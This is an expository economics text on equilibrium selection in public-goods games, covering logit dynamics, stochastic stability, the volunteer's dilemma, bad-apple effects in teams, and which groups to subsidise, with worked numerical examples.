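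For the three farmers, each metre cost each farmer 1 and was worth 3 to each, so one farmer's benefit from a metre equalled the three farmers' combined cost. Every height from 0 to 5 therefore has a potential of 0, and the rule doesn't distinguish between them. If a metre costs each farmer 0.9, the rule selects 5 metres. At 1.1 it selects no dyke, which loses 28.5 in welfare, compared with a bound of 30. With a fourth farmer and a cost of 0.9, the combined cost rises to 3.6, so the selected height falls from 5 to 0, although one more farmer benefits from each metre.

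The sum matters because one low contribution wastes everybody else's. A farmer who builds a metre higher must trust all the others to do the same, and the more farmers there are, the less likely it is that all of them will. The minimum-effort game has strategic complementarity, since extra effort is more worthwhile when others try harder. Slight uncertainty about payoffs therefore leads to the same condition, and Basteck and colleagues prove that the outcome doesn't depend on the distribution of the errors as long as marginal costs do not fall and marginal benefits do not rise with effort.

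They split the game into steps, each a choice between one level of effort and the next. This lets the rule handle rising costs, where it may select a height between the extremes. Suppose the five metres cost each of the three farmers 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.4 and 1.7 in turn, and a metre is still worth 3 to each. Their combined costs are 1.5, 2.4, 3.3, 4.2 and 5.1. Only the first two are below 3, so the rule selects a height of 2 metres. Welfare there is 14.1, compared with 28.5 at the full height, which is also an equilibrium and which all three farmers prefer.

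## Long-run play when players sometimes err

Myatt and Wallace justify selecting the equilibrium with the highest potential by a process that requires little of the players. At each step, a randomly chosen player looks at the others' current contributions and reconsiders their own, without predicting how the others will react.

If the player who moves always switches to a best reply, play settles in an equilibrium that depends on where it started. In the three-player project, no one changes if no one contributes at the start, and A and B never change once both contribute. If only A contributes at the start, the next player to move determines the outcome. A would withdraw, while B or C would join, so play ends in one of three equilibria with equal probability.

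When players occasionally err, long-run play does not depend on the starting point, because errors eventually move play out of every equilibrium. The share of time that play spends in each outcome settles to a fixed value.

### Logit response

Economists usually model the errors with logit response. When chance picks player $i$ and the others are playing $s_{-i}$, the player chooses action $a$ with probability

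$$\frac{e^{\lambda u_i(a,s_{-i})}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\lambda u_i(a',s_{-i})}}.$$

The parameter $\lambda\ge 0$ measures the players' precision. At $\lambda=0$ they choose at random, and when $\lambda$ is large they almost always choose a best reply. Players make an error less often when it lowers their payoff more. With $\lambda=1$ and nobody contributing, A would lose 2 by contributing and does so 12% of the time, while C would lose 7 and does so 0.09% of the time. The same formula describes players who always choose what is best for them at that moment but whose payoffs vary randomly from one revision to the next.

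If the game has a potential $\Phi$, the long-run shares take a simple form. Take two outcomes $s$ and $s'$ that differ only in player $i$'s action. The denominator in the formula is the same in both, so the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$, divided by the probability of moving back, is

$$e^{\lambda[u_i(s')-u_i(s)]}=e^{\lambda[\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)]}.$$

Now suppose play is in each outcome with probability

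$$\pi(s)=\frac{e^{\lambda\Phi(s)}}{\sum_{z}e^{\lambda\Phi(z)}}.$$

Under this distribution, for any two outcomes $s$ and $s'$, a move from $s$ to $s'$ is as likely as a move from $s'$ to $s$, so the probabilities stay the same from one step to the next. Because errors allow play to get from any outcome to any other, no other distribution has this property, and play approaches this one from every starting point. Lawrence Blume pointed out this connection between logit response and potential functions.

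The table shows the long-run shares for the three-player project.

| Precision $\lambda$ | A and B | A and C | B and C | Nobody | Other outcomes | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 50% | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 14% | 5% | 9% | 7% | 19.8 |
| 1 | 92.7% | 4.6% | 0.6% | 1.7% | 0.3% | 23.3 |
| 3 | 99.99% | 0.01% | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 24.0 |

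Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2010) point out in *Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics* that adding a constant to a player's payoffs does not change these shares, because the constant cancels out of the formula, whereas doubling everybody's payoffs has the same effect as doubling $\lambda$.

### Which equilibrium survives when errors become rare

An equilibrium is stochastically stable if play continues to spend a positive share of time in it as errors become very rare. Under logit response, an outcome whose potential is $g$ below the maximum occurs $e^{-\lambda g}$ times as often as one with the highest potential. This factor shrinks to 0 as $\lambda$ grows, so the stochastically stable outcomes are exactly those with the highest potential. In the three-player project, only the outcome where A and B contribute is stochastically stable.

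In a threshold project that needs $m$ contributors, where every player has value $v$ and cost $c$, logit errors thus select provision if $v>mc$. *Airdrop Games* (Georganas, Kiayias and Penna, 2025) proves this for the launch of a blockchain system. The developer gives people free tokens, which become valuable only if enough recipients do some work for the system. In one example, the tokens are worth 10 to each of ten people if at least five participate, at a cost of 1 each. Since 10 is more than 5 × 1, the launch succeeds in the long run.

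The rule makes such a launch expensive. If the system is worth $V$ and the developer distributes a fraction $\rho$ of it equally among $n$ people, each person's share must exceed the costs of all $m$ participants, so $\rho V$ must exceed $nmc$. In this example the developer must give away more than 50 for work that costs the participants 5. Suppose the system is worth 100 if the launch succeeds and 40 if it fails. Participants then compare their costs with their share of the 60 that success adds, so the developer must give away more than five sixths of the tokens and keeps less than 17. The developer prefers to give away nothing and keep 40 when the launch fails, although success would create 60 in value for a cost of 5.

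### Different errors select different equilibria

Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and independently Peyton Young, brought this method into economics in 1993. In their models, a mistake is equally likely however much it lowers the player's payoff. In *Evolution in Teams*, Myatt and Wallace (2003) model errors differently. Whenever a player revises, their cost and net benefit differ from the usual $c$ and $v-c$ by small, normally distributed amounts, and the player chooses what is best given these temporary payoffs.

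The error models can be compared by how play moves between the two kinds of equilibrium. Starting from no contributions, $m-1$ players must err in turn, each contributing at a loss of $c$. The next player then gains $v-c$ by joining, so that step is not an error. In the other direction, one error is enough. If a contributor withdraws, giving up $v-c$, the project fails and the remaining contributors do better to leave too. As errors become rare, play is almost always in the equilibrium that is harder to leave.

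Under logit response, an error that costs $L$ has a probability of about $e^{-\lambda L}$, so the difficulty of a sequence of errors is the sum of their costs. The comparison is between $(m-1)c$ and $v-c$, which gives the rule $v>mc$ again. With normal shocks whose variance is proportional to a small number $\varepsilon$, the probability falls roughly like $e^{-L^2/2\varepsilon}$, so the squares of the costs count. If both kinds of shock have the same variance, provision is selected if $(v-c)^2>(m-1)c^2$, or

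$$v>\left(1+\sqrt{m-1}\right)c.$$

When two contributors are needed, both rules select the risk-dominant equilibrium. They disagree in larger projects. The table shows the case of $v=5$, $c=1$ and $m=10$.

| Type of error | Difficulty of starting the project | Difficulty of ending it | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors equally likely | 9 errors | 1 error | Nobody contributes |
| Logit | $9\times1=9$ | 4 | Nobody contributes |
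| Normal shocks, equal variances | $9\times1^2=9$ | $4^2=16$ | Ten contribute |

In a group of 20, these outcomes have welfare of 0 and 90. With these values of $v$ and $c$, provision is selected for up to 4 required contributors under logit errors and up to 16 under normal shocks. If all errors are equally likely, provision is never the only stable outcome. Myatt and Wallace give the example of an Oxford rowing crew that can't train unless all eight members turn up. For early training to be selected, it must be worth eight times its cost to each rower under the logit rule, but only about 3.65 times under normal shocks.

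The long-run outcome also depends on the two variances. If the standard deviation of the net benefit is twice that of the cost, the difficulty of ending the project in the table falls from 16 to 4, and again nobody contributes in the long run. It is hard to see how an observer could know this ratio in advance.

Neither rule depends on the number of players who aren't needed, but this number matters if errors are more common. Myatt and Wallace calculate the long-run shares of time for a project with $v=3$, $c=1$ and $m=10$, which fails under both rules. With a variance of 0.3 for both shocks, a group of 20 spends most of its time with few or no contributors, while a group of 50 usually has a working team. A lone contributor in a group of 50 is rarely picked at random to reconsider, so others have time to join.

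The result also depends on whether players revise their choices one at a time or simultaneously. *Airdrop Games* and both models by Myatt and Wallace let one player move at a time. *The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics* (2015) studies players who each put a job on one of several identical machines and may move simultaneously. Many players can then switch to the same lightly loaded machine, and even the outcome with all jobs on one machine is stochastically stable, although it isn't a Nash equilibrium.

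Attitudes to risk matter too. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) covers two-player games in which one equilibrium is better for both players and the other consists of the actions with the best worst case. A project that needs contributions from both players is such a game, because a player who doesn't contribute can't lose anything. The long-run outcome switches from one equilibrium to the other at a particular attitude to risk, under both logit response and another revision rule.

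### Average welfare and the price of stochastic anarchy

Long-run shares suggest a way to measure welfare without deciding which equilibrium to count. Weight the welfare of every outcome by its share of the time:

$$\overline W=\sum_s\pi(s)\,W(s).$$

Auletta and colleagues call this long-run average the stationary expected social welfare. It includes the time players spend outside equilibrium, when they may pay for a project that fails. In the three-player project, the average is 23.3 at a precision of 1. The optimum is 1.03 times that, whereas the price of anarchy is infinite.

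Auletta and colleagues calculate the average total cost in a three-player congestion game whose worst equilibrium has a total cost of 15, against an optimum of 6. This is the largest ratio possible in games of that kind. If the players chose at random, their average total cost would be 13.5, below that of the worst equilibrium, and the average approaches 6 as their precision increases.

*The Price of Stochastic Anarchy* (Chung, Ligett and colleagues, 2008) divides the cost of the worst stochastically stable outcome by the cost of the optimum. Players remember recent rounds, repeat whatever worked best for them in a sample of those rounds, and occasionally choose at random. Suppose two people each have a job that takes 1 minute on one machine and 100 minutes on the other, and each is using their slow machine. If either moved alone, the two jobs would share a machine and take 101 minutes, so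 this is an equilibrium, and it costs 100 times the optimum. If both happen to move in the same round, each remembers a time of 1 minute and repeats the choice.

The ordinary price of anarchy has no upper limit in games with two such jobs and two machines, but the price of stochastic anarchy is 2. Chung and colleagues note that this equals the price of anarchy for strong equilibria, although the players in their model make no agreements.

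For contribution games, the corresponding ratio is optimal welfare divided by welfare in the worst stochastically stable outcome. In the project with 20 players, $v=5$, $c=1$ and $m=10$, this ratio is 1 under normal shocks and infinite under logit errors. Unlike the price of anarchy, it therefore depends on the error model as well as the game.

### Production targets

Myatt and Wallace use average welfare to work out when an organizer should throw away part of what a group produces. In their main example, each of two players can contribute at a cost. Suppose that cost is 4, and the good is worth 6 to each player if one contributes and 9 if both do. A second contribution adds only 3 to each player's benefit, which is less than its cost, so exactly one player contributes in a pure equilibrium. Welfare is then $12-4=8$, compared with $18-8=10$ if both contributed.

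Now the organizer sets a target of two contributions and discards whatever a single contributor produces. Both contributing becomes an equilibrium, but so does neither contributing. With the target, the potential is 1 if both contribute, 0 if neither does and −4 if only one does. Without the target, it is 2 if one contributes. The formula for $\pi(s)$ gives these averages:

| Precision $\lambda$ | Average welfare without a target | Average welfare with a target |
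|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| Errors vanish | 8 | 10 |

With the target and a precision of 1, both players contribute 72% of the time, but 27% of the time neither contributes and welfare is 0. At a precision of 3, this failure occurs only 5% of the time. The target becomes worthwhile at a precision of about 1.4.

The target would not help if contributing cost slightly more. If $c$ were 4.6, the potential with both contributing would be $9-9.2=-0.2$, so nobody would contribute when errors are rare. Average welfare would approach 0 with the target, compared with 7.4 without it. In general, the target raises welfare if the cost is below a cutoff, which is 0 when players choose at random and approaches half the good's value when both contribute as errors vanish.

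Myatt and Wallace prove that the organizer should always discard either all or none of the output produced when there is only one contributor. At a precision of 3, discarding a tenth of it lowers average welfare from 8.04 to 7.17, because the players still spend most of their time with one contributor and now get less. Discarding half raises average welfare to 9.49, and discarding everything raises it to 9.53. Each further cut does less harm than the last, because the players spend less and less time with only one contributor.

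They also derive a test for whether to keep the output in a given outcome. Let $w$ and $\Phi$ be the welfare and potential of that outcome if the organizer keeps the output, and $w_0$ and $\Phi_0$ if the organizer discards it. The output is worth keeping if

$$\frac{w\,e^{\lambda\Phi}-w_0\,e^{\lambda\Phi_0}}{e^{\lambda\Phi}-e^{\lambda\Phi_0}}\ge W^{\max},$$

where $W^{\max}$ is the highest average welfare the organizer can achieve. For a single contributor in the example, the left-hand side is 8.03 at a precision of 1, which is above the best average of 7.86, so the output should stay. At a precision of 3 it is 8.00, below the best average of 9.53, so the output should go.

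When errors are rare, the test becomes simple. The organizer should find the highest welfare among the outcomes with positive potential, those that one person would be willing to fund alone, and discard the output of any outcome with lower welfare. The published version, *Evolution, Teamwork and Collective Action* (2009), describes the best threshold as the output that one person would be just willing to provide alone.

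In the earlier example with four players and a good worth $\sqrt X$ to each, this again gives a target just under 4. If errors are somewhat more common, a higher target can be better, because the players often exceed the minimum by accident. If errors are very common, it is best to have no target.

A target works only if players believe the organizer will enforce it. Once one person has contributed, everyone would be better off keeping the result, even if it falls short of the target. Bengt Holmström argued in 1982 that a team can't credibly promise to destroy its own output and needs an outsider to do it. A quorum written into a committee's rules may serve this purpose.

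### Errors on a network

When only neighbours benefit from a contribution, the type of error players make can determine how many people contribute. In *Stochastic stability in best shot network games*, Boncinelli and Pin (2012) study players who want to contribute exactly when none of their neighbours does. Their 2010 working paper, *Stochastic Stability in the Best Shot Game*, opens with an example of five commuters. Ann and Eve don't know each other, but both know Bob, Cindy and Dan, who don't know one another. Each commuter gives lifts to friends and drives only if no friend is driving. In one equilibrium Ann and Eve drive, and in the other Bob, Cindy and Dan do.

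Suppose the only possible error is that a car breaks down. If Ann's car fails, her three friends still get a lift from Eve, so nobody changes their plans and Ann drives again after the repair. The friends start driving only if Ann's and Eve's cars fail together. Once the friends are the drivers, it takes three simultaneous breakdowns for Ann and Eve to replace them. So as breakdowns become rare, the commuters spend almost all their time in the equilibrium with three drivers.

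Boncinelli and Pin prove that, on every network, when contributors sometimes fail, the stochastically stable equilibria are those with the most contributors. To move from one equilibrium to another, every contributor who doesn't contribute in the new one must fail. Moving to an equilibrium with fewer contributors therefore takes more failures than moving back, and the difference equals the difference in the number of contributors. In the row of three households, the selected equilibrium has a lamp at each end, although a single lamp in the middle gives higher welfare.

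The result changes if non-contributors err as often as contributors. If Bob drives without needing to, Ann and Eve can both leave their cars at home and ride with him, and Cindy and Dan then have to drive. One unnecessary trip by Ann can start the reverse change, so both equilibria are stochastically stable. The working paper's example, with 20 players who have four neighbours each, has 132 pure equilibria with between four and eight contributors. All 132 are stable if non-contributors err as often as contributors, but if only contributors err, the single equilibrium with eight contributors is the only stable one.

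In an intermediate case, contributors err with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and non-contributors with probability $\varepsilon^k$. For the five commuters, both equilibria are stable if $k$ is at most 2, and only the one with three drivers is stable if $k$ is larger. So the number of drivers determines which equilibrium is stable only if unnecessary trips are much rarer than breakdowns.

Many theorists regard this sensitivity as a weakness, because a theorist can select almost any equilibrium by making suitable assumptions about errors. Boncinelli and Pin consider it a strength, because modellers can choose errors that fit the situation. Their position is convincing when the errors have a physical cause, as with cars and lamps, but harder to defend when they are lapses of judgement that nobody has measured.

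The shape of the network can also affect which equilibria players reach. *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks* (2026) cites work on coordination games, by Glenn Ellison on rings and by Matthew Jackson and Alison Watts on stars, in which the outcome depends on both the network and the error model.

A model without errors can also give a single prediction. López-Pintado (2016), in *Influence networks and public goods*, lets players choose best replies but redraws the links between them at random over time. If everyone observes $d$ others, the share $\theta$ of people who contribute settles where $\theta=(1-\theta)^d$, because a player contributes only if none of the $d$ people they observe does. With $d=2$, about 38% contribute. Individuals keep switching, but the share converges to this value from every starting point. This share is too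 low because people ignore the benefit of their contribution to those who observe them. If the good is worth 10 and costs 4, welfare is highest when about 63% contribute.

### How long the long run is

Selection is sharpest when errors are rare, but rare errors also make play slow to leave a bad equilibrium. In the token example, where five of ten people must participate at a cost of 1 for a reward of 10 each, the token launches successfully nearly all the time in the long run. But if no one participates at the start, at least four people must participate at a loss before anyone gains by joining. At a precision of 3, the ten need about 5,900 revisions on average to reach five participants. If each person reconsiders once a day, this takes about a year and seven months. At a precision of 6, it takes about 540 million revisions, or almost 150,000 years.

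Georganas and colleagues prove that the waiting time can grow exponentially with the gap between the required number and the number who would participate by mistake. Bigger rewards don't shorten the wait, because they affect nobody's choice until the group is one person short. If the reward in the example rose from 10 to 100, the average wait would stay about the same. Halving the cost to 0.5 would shorten it from 5,900 revisions to about 94. In their simulations, too, lower costs speed up success, while larger rewards only help to maintain it.

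Play doesn't always take long to come close to its long-run shares. Auletta and colleagues prove that in the congestion game with three players, the time needed stays below a fixed limit however precise the players are. But in two-player coordination games it grows exponentially with precision, and a threshold project that needs both players is such a game.

Myatt and Wallace acknowledge that the time needed to move between equilibria may be "question-beggingly large" when errors are rare, in which case the starting point may matter most. They reply that their results on average welfare hold at every level of precision, and that play reaches its long-run pattern sooner when errors are common. This reply supports their results on average welfare better than those on selection, because when errors are frequent enough for play to move quickly, players also spend a noticeable part of their time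 outside the selected equilibrium.

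## Players who differ in cost, value and reliability

When all players value the good equally, logit errors favour the outcome with the highest potential, so the players with the lowest costs provide the good if anybody does. This result fails when players value the good differently, because such a game generally has no exact potential. The long-run outcome depends instead on which arrangement is hardest for errors to disturb, and in that arrangement players with higher costs may provide the good, or nobody may.

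### The volunteer who is hardest to dislodge

Suppose one volunteer is enough to provide a good. A values the good at 4 and can provide it for 3, while B values it at 20 and can provide it for 5. Welfare is 21 if A volunteers and 19 if B does, and both arrangements are equilibria.

If A is the only volunteer, A can stop by mistake, giving up 4 to save 3, for a loss of 1. Whichever player moves next then gains by volunteering. B can also volunteer needlessly, at a loss of 5, after which A can stop. If B is the only volunteer, B loses 15 by stopping by mistake, but A can volunteer needlessly at a loss of 3, after which B can stop. The smallest mistake that can end A's volunteering is therefore a loss of 1, compared with 3 for B's. Under logit errors with a precision of 1, B is the only volunteer 83% of the time and A 13%. At a precision of 3, B's share exceeds 99%.

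Myatt and Wallace (2008), in *An evolutionary analysis of the volunteer's dilemma*, characterize long-run play in such games and find that a "reliable" player may provide the good even when another player has a lower cost. They suggest open-source software as an application. For instance, a programmer who could fix a bug quickly but hardly uses the program may drop out, while a slower one who depends on it keeps contributing.

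For any number of players, the difficulty of dislodging volunteer $i$ under logit errors is

$$d_i=\min\Big(v_i-c_i,\ \min_{j\ne i}c_j\Big),$$

the smaller of $i$'s own loss from stopping and the lowest cost at which somebody else could volunteer needlessly. As errors become rare, play spends all its time with the volunteer whose $d_i$ is largest. If several players tie, they share the time. The cheapest player is sure to be the long-run volunteer if the good is worth more than twice its cost to that player. In that case the cheapest player's $d_i$ exceeds their own cost, and nobody else's can, because the cheapest player could always replace them at that cost.

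Beyond a certain point, greater reliability doesn't make a player more likely to volunteer in the long run. Add a third player, C, who values the good at 30 and can provide it for 9. C would lose 21 by stopping, while B would lose 15, but a needless contribution by A, costing 3, can lead either of them to stop. B and C therefore each volunteer half the time in the long run, although C's cost is almost twice B's. Average welfare is 47, compared with 51 if A volunteered.

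The problem disappears if the player with the lowest cost also values the good most. That player has the largest net benefit and is the hardest to replace, so both terms in the formula favour the efficient volunteer. Suppose the player with a cost of 3 values the good at 20, and the player with a cost of 5 values it at 6. The smallest mistake that dislodges the first as volunteer costs 5, while the smallest that dislodges the second costs 1. The 2006 working paper, also titled *An evolutionary analysis of the volunteer's dilemma*, states the general result that provision costs no more, and sometimes less, when higher values go with lower costs.

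When the association is reversed, the loss can be very large. Suppose A's value and cost stay at 4 and 3, but B values the good at 102 and can provide it for 100. A would lose 1 by stopping volunteering and B would lose 2, so B is the long-run volunteer. Welfare is then 6, but it would be 103 if A volunteered.

That prediction compares a loss of 1 to A with a loss of 2 to B, and logit response with a common precision assumes that a unit matters equally to both. But a loss of 2 may be barely noticeable to B, who has 102 at stake. If each player's errors depend instead on the loss as a fraction of their own value, the game does have a potential, which equals $1-c_i/v_i$ when $i$ volunteers alone. The long-run volunteer is then the player with the lowest ratio of cost to value, which is A (0.75, against 0.98 for B). Risk dominance also selects the equilibrium in which A volunteers.

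### Waiting for somebody else to act

Players who can see whether the good has been supplied may wait, hoping that someone else will supply it. Christopher Bliss and Barry Nalebuff (1984), in *Dragon-Slaying and Ballroom Dancing*, study a good that any one person can supply, at a cost that only that person knows. People with higher costs plan to wait longer, so the person with the lowest cost supplies the good, but only after a delay.

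Suppose $n$ players each value the good at 10, and each believes that the others' costs are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. Delay shrinks all payoffs at a rate $r$. A player with cost $c$ who waits a moment longer loses $r(10-c)$ per unit of time, but saves $c$ if somebody else steps forward. Balancing the two gives a planned wait of

$$T(c)=\frac{n-1}{r}\left[\frac{10}{10-c}+\ln\frac{10-c}{10}-1\right].$$

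With two players and a discount rate $r$ of 5% a week, a player with a cost of 3 waits 1.4 weeks and one with a cost of 5 would wait 6.1. The player with the lower cost therefore supplies the good, and the delay reduces both players' payoffs by 7%. More patient players wait proportionally longer, so this loss doesn't depend on $r$.

In larger groups a player with a given cost waits longer, but the group is also more likely to include someone with a very low cost. If the lowest cost equals its expected value, the loss from delay is 9% for two players, 4% for ten and 0.5% for a hundred. Bliss and Nalebuff prove that private supply can become fully efficient as the group grows without limit. In the mixed equilibrium of the one-shot volunteer's dilemma, by contrast, supply becomes less reliable as groups grow.

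If values differ too, the planned wait depends on the ratio of cost to value, provided that each player knows only their own ratio and expects the others' to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The player with the lowest ratio then acts first, even though another player may have a lower cost. The rules imply the following in four two-player games.

| A's value and cost | B's value and cost | Welfare if A or B volunteers | Logit errors | Risk dominance or waiting |
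|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 2 | 10 and 5 | 18 or 15 | A | A |
| 4 and 3 | 20 and 5 | 21 or 19 | B | B |
| 4 and 3 | 102 and 100 | 103 or 6 | B | A |
| 10 and 3 | 40 and 5 | 47 or 45 | A | B |

A is the efficient volunteer in every row, but all the rules are guaranteed to select A only when both players value the good equally. The ratio rules do best in the third game and logit errors do best in the fourth, so neither supports a general claim that groups find the efficient volunteer.

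### Strong and weak players

Among animals, the strong members of a group provide the public good in some species and the weak members in others. *Evolutionary stability in the asymmetric volunteer's dilemma* (2014) attributes this difference to which behaviour is common at first. That behaviour can persist, so populations with the same costs and benefits may end up with different kinds of volunteer.

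The first game in the table illustrates the mechanism. Suppose A is strong, with a cost of 2, and B is weak, with a cost of 5. In a large population, strong and weak animals meet in pairs, and the more successful behaviour spreads within each type. Strong animals do better by volunteering as long as fewer than 80% of the weak volunteer, and weak animals do better by volunteering as long as fewer than 50% of the strong do. If 60% of each type volunteer at the start, volunteering spreads among the strong and dies out among the weak, and welfare per pair ends at 18. If 40% of the strong and 90% of the weak volunteer at the start, volunteering spreads among the weak and dies out among the strong, and welfare per pair ends at 15.

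The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which 50% of strong players and 80% of weak players volunteer. Strong players volunteer less often, even though volunteering costs them less, because their probability of volunteering has to keep weak players indifferent between volunteering and not. Diekmann's 1993 model has this odd feature. Evolution doesn't settle at this equilibrium, because small departures from it grow.

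The 2014 article finds that when there is one strong player and several weak ones, the strong player follows a pure strategy while the weak ones randomise. Suppose the good is worth 10 to everyone, the strong player's cost is 3 and each of two weak players has a cost of 5. If the strong player never volunteers, each weak player volunteers half the time, and the good is not provided 25% of the time. The strong player stays out because this gives it 7.5 on average, compared with 7 from volunteering. Total welfare is 17.5, compared with 27 if only the strong player volunteered. This equilibrium would not survive a third weak player, because each weak player would then volunteer only 29% of the time, the good would not be provided 35% of the time, and the strong player would do better by volunteering.

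The article contrasts these results with Selten's 1980 model, in which only the strong provide the good. The results also conflict with the long-run prediction under logit errors, where the strong player volunteers whenever the values are equal, whatever the starting point. This is partly because the two predictions apply over different lengths of time. If B is volunteering in the first game, A must volunteer needlessly, at a loss of 2, before the roles can change. At a precision of 3, the change takes about 1,600 revisions on average. The model in which the starting point decides who volunteers therefore fits groups that revise their choices only a few times, and the logit model fits groups that revise them constantly.

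### One bad apple

When a project needs several contributors, differences between players affect both who contributes and whether the project succeeds. In *Evolution in Teams*, Myatt and Wallace study what happens to a working team when a "bad apple", a player with a higher cost, joins the pool of potential contributors. The project needs five contributors and is worth 4 to every player. Contributing costs ordinary players 1 on average and the bad apple 2, so the bad apple still gains from a successful project. As before, normal shocks of equal variance affect costs and net benefits.

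They compare six ordinary players with the same six plus the bad apple. At a variance of 1, the extra player makes almost no difference. At 0.5, they report that the extra player makes success substantially less likely. At 0.25, they report that the six players alone have a working team almost all the time, but with the seventh the project mostly fails.

This happens because the bad apple sometimes takes an ordinary contributor's place and then quits easily. With normal shocks, the difficulty of a mistake is its squared loss, which is $(4-1)^2=9$ when an ordinary contributor quits but only $(4-2)^2=4$ when the bad apple does. Building a team from nothing takes four mistaken contributions, with a total difficulty of 4.

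That comparison is a tie, and it leaves out a step. The bad apple must first join a team that doesn't need it, and this mistake also has difficulty $2^2=4$. A spare ordinary player can then join by a mistake of difficulty 1, which lets the bad apple leave without causing a collapse. Collapse by this route therefore has difficulty $4+4-1=7$. We subtract 1 because the bad apple stays in the team only briefly anyway. Since 7 is more than 4, the team should survive when errors are rare.

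Solving the model for its long-run shares confirms this. At a variance of 1, the project succeeds about 67% of the time with or without the bad apple. At 0.5, the bad apple lowers the success rate from about 95% to between 88% and 89%. At 0.25, the rate falls from over 99.9% to about 99%, which makes failure many times more common. The reported reversal does not occur with these numbers.

A bad apple can still ruin a team when the project would otherwise have succeeded by a smaller margin. Suppose the same project needs nine contributors instead of five. Building a team then has a difficulty of 8. Without the bad apple, collapse has a difficulty of 9, so the project succeeds in the long run. The bad apple lowers the difficulty of collapse to 7, so nobody contributes.

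Under logit errors, a higher cost is not enough to make somebody a bad apple. If the newcomer values the good as much as everyone else, the potential is still highest when the cheapest team contributes, so the long-run outcome doesn't change. The newcomer must also care less about the project. Let ordinary players have value $v$ and cost $c$, and the newcomer a lower value $v'$ and a higher cost $c'$, with $v'>c'$. A team of $m$ ordinary players that would succeed on its own, because $v-c>(m-1)c$, fails in the long run if

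$$\max(c',\,v'-c)<(m-1)c.$$

Suppose a project needs contributions from five of six players, each of whom has a contribution cost of 1 and values the project at 6. Collapse takes one mistake costing 5, while rebuilding takes four mistakes costing 1 each, for a total of 4. The team therefore lasts in the long run, and welfare is 31. Now add a player who values the project at 3.5 and has a contribution cost of 2. This player joins by a mistake costing 2 and quits by one costing 1.5, while an ordinary player can replace it by a mistake costing 1. The difficulty of collapse falls to $2+1.5-1=2.5$, below the 4 that rebuilding takes. In the long run nobody contributes and welfare is 0, even though one more person would benefit from the project.

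Myatt and Wallace (2008), in *When does one bad apple spoil the barrel?*, analyse projects of this kind with quantal responses, a family of error models that includes logit. They find that the correlation between players' costs and values affects whether the project succeeds, and conclude that a group may have good reason to limit who can contribute. In the example, the newcomer would gain from being barred, because it would bear no cost and get 3.5 instead of nothing.

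Unpredictable players can do the same damage even if their average costs are no higher than anyone else's. Myatt and Wallace (2005), in *The Evolution of Collective Action*, give the example of a person with particularly variable costs, who may replace an existing contributor and so cause a collapse. Suppose the earlier project, with a value of 4, a cost of 1 and five contributors, gains a player with the same averages but shocks three times as large. Dividing squared losses by the variance gives this player a difficulty of 1/9 for joining needlessly and 1 for quitting. The erratic player soon joins the team, which collapses when that player quits. Rebuilding has a difficulty of about 3.1 even with the erratic player's help, so the group ends up without the project.

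The 2005 paper also finds that successful teams consist either of the most efficient contributors or of those with the most idiosyncratic preferences. Both kinds join easily, because a needless contribution costs efficient players little and idiosyncratic players often have a day when it costs them nothing. They stay if their commitment is firm enough. An erratic player therefore strengthens the team if the variation affects joining but weakens it if the variation affects quitting, and an organizer would find it hard to tell in advance which it will affect.

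### Whom to subsidise

A planner who wants a project to succeed can pay some of the players to take part. In *Who Matters in Coordination Problems?*, Sákovics and Steiner (2012) work out which players to pay when everyone is slightly uncertain about how hard success will be.

They start with a project that needs both of two players and apply risk dominance. In the earlier example with values of 4 and 20 and costs of 3 and 6, the players' cost-to-value ratios summed to 1.05, slightly too much for provision. A subsidy of 0.2 to player 1 lowers the sum by 0.05, which is just enough. Because player 2 values the project at 20, the same reduction through player 2 takes a subsidy of 1. The planner should pay the player who cares less about the project, because player 2 responds strongly to any sign that player 1 will contribute, while player 1 responds weakly to player 2.

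The same logic applies to large populations. Suppose people belong to groups, where group $g$ has $m_g$ members, each with a weight $w_g$ that measures how much their participation matters. Scale the weights so that the products $m_gw_g$ add up to 1. The project succeeds if the weighted share of participants reaches a required level $R$, which everybody observes with a small private error. Joining costs $c_g$ and brings $b_g$ if the project succeeds. As the errors vanish, the only equilibrium is for everybody to join if

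$$R<1-\sum_g m_gw_g\frac{c_g}{b_g}$$

and for nobody to join if $R$ is higher. With three groups of equal size and weight that share the costs of A, B and C in the three-player project, and a benefit of 10 for each participant, the average ratio is 0.43. The project then goes ahead if it needs less than about 57% of the population.

The derivation uses people's beliefs at their switching points, where they are indifferent between joining and staying out and so must think the chance of success is exactly $c_g/b_g$. Groups that join even when the others are mostly staying out are pessimistic at their switching points, and groups that join only after the others have done so are optimistic. Sákovics and Steiner prove that these beliefs offset each other so that, averaged by weight, people at their switching points think every level of participation from 0 to 100% equally likely. The average chance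 they give to reaching $R$ is therefore $1-R$, and setting this equal to the weighted average of $c_g/b_g$ gives the cutoff. They describe optimism as a resource in fixed supply, which a subsidy can move from one group to another but can't increase.

A subsidy of 1 to every member of group $g$ costs $m_g$ and raises the cutoff by $m_gw_g/b_g$, so each unit of money raises it by $w_g/b_g$. The cheapest policy subsidizes the groups with the highest ratio first, covering each group's full cost before moving on to the next. Neither group size nor the cost of joining affects this order. Paying people who are close to joining wastes money if those left without a subsidy care little about what others do. Better information doesn't make a group more influential.

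Sákovics and Steiner point to shopping malls, where department stores receive large rent discounts, as Pashigian and Gould documented in 1998. Department stores bring in customers for the other shops but depend little on the customers those shops attract, so they have a high weight and a low benefit. By the same criteria, bailouts of car makers in a recession are questionable, because the industry has large effects on the rest of the economy but its own sales are also very sensitive to the state of the economy.

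Like the other results on uncertain payoffs, the recommendation applies only where participation becomes more attractive as others join. Sákovics and Steiner allow outsiders to benefit, but $b_g$ must then be the extra benefit that participants get over outsiders. For a streetlight that shines on everybody, that extra benefit is zero in a large population, so no one joins if joining has any positive cost.

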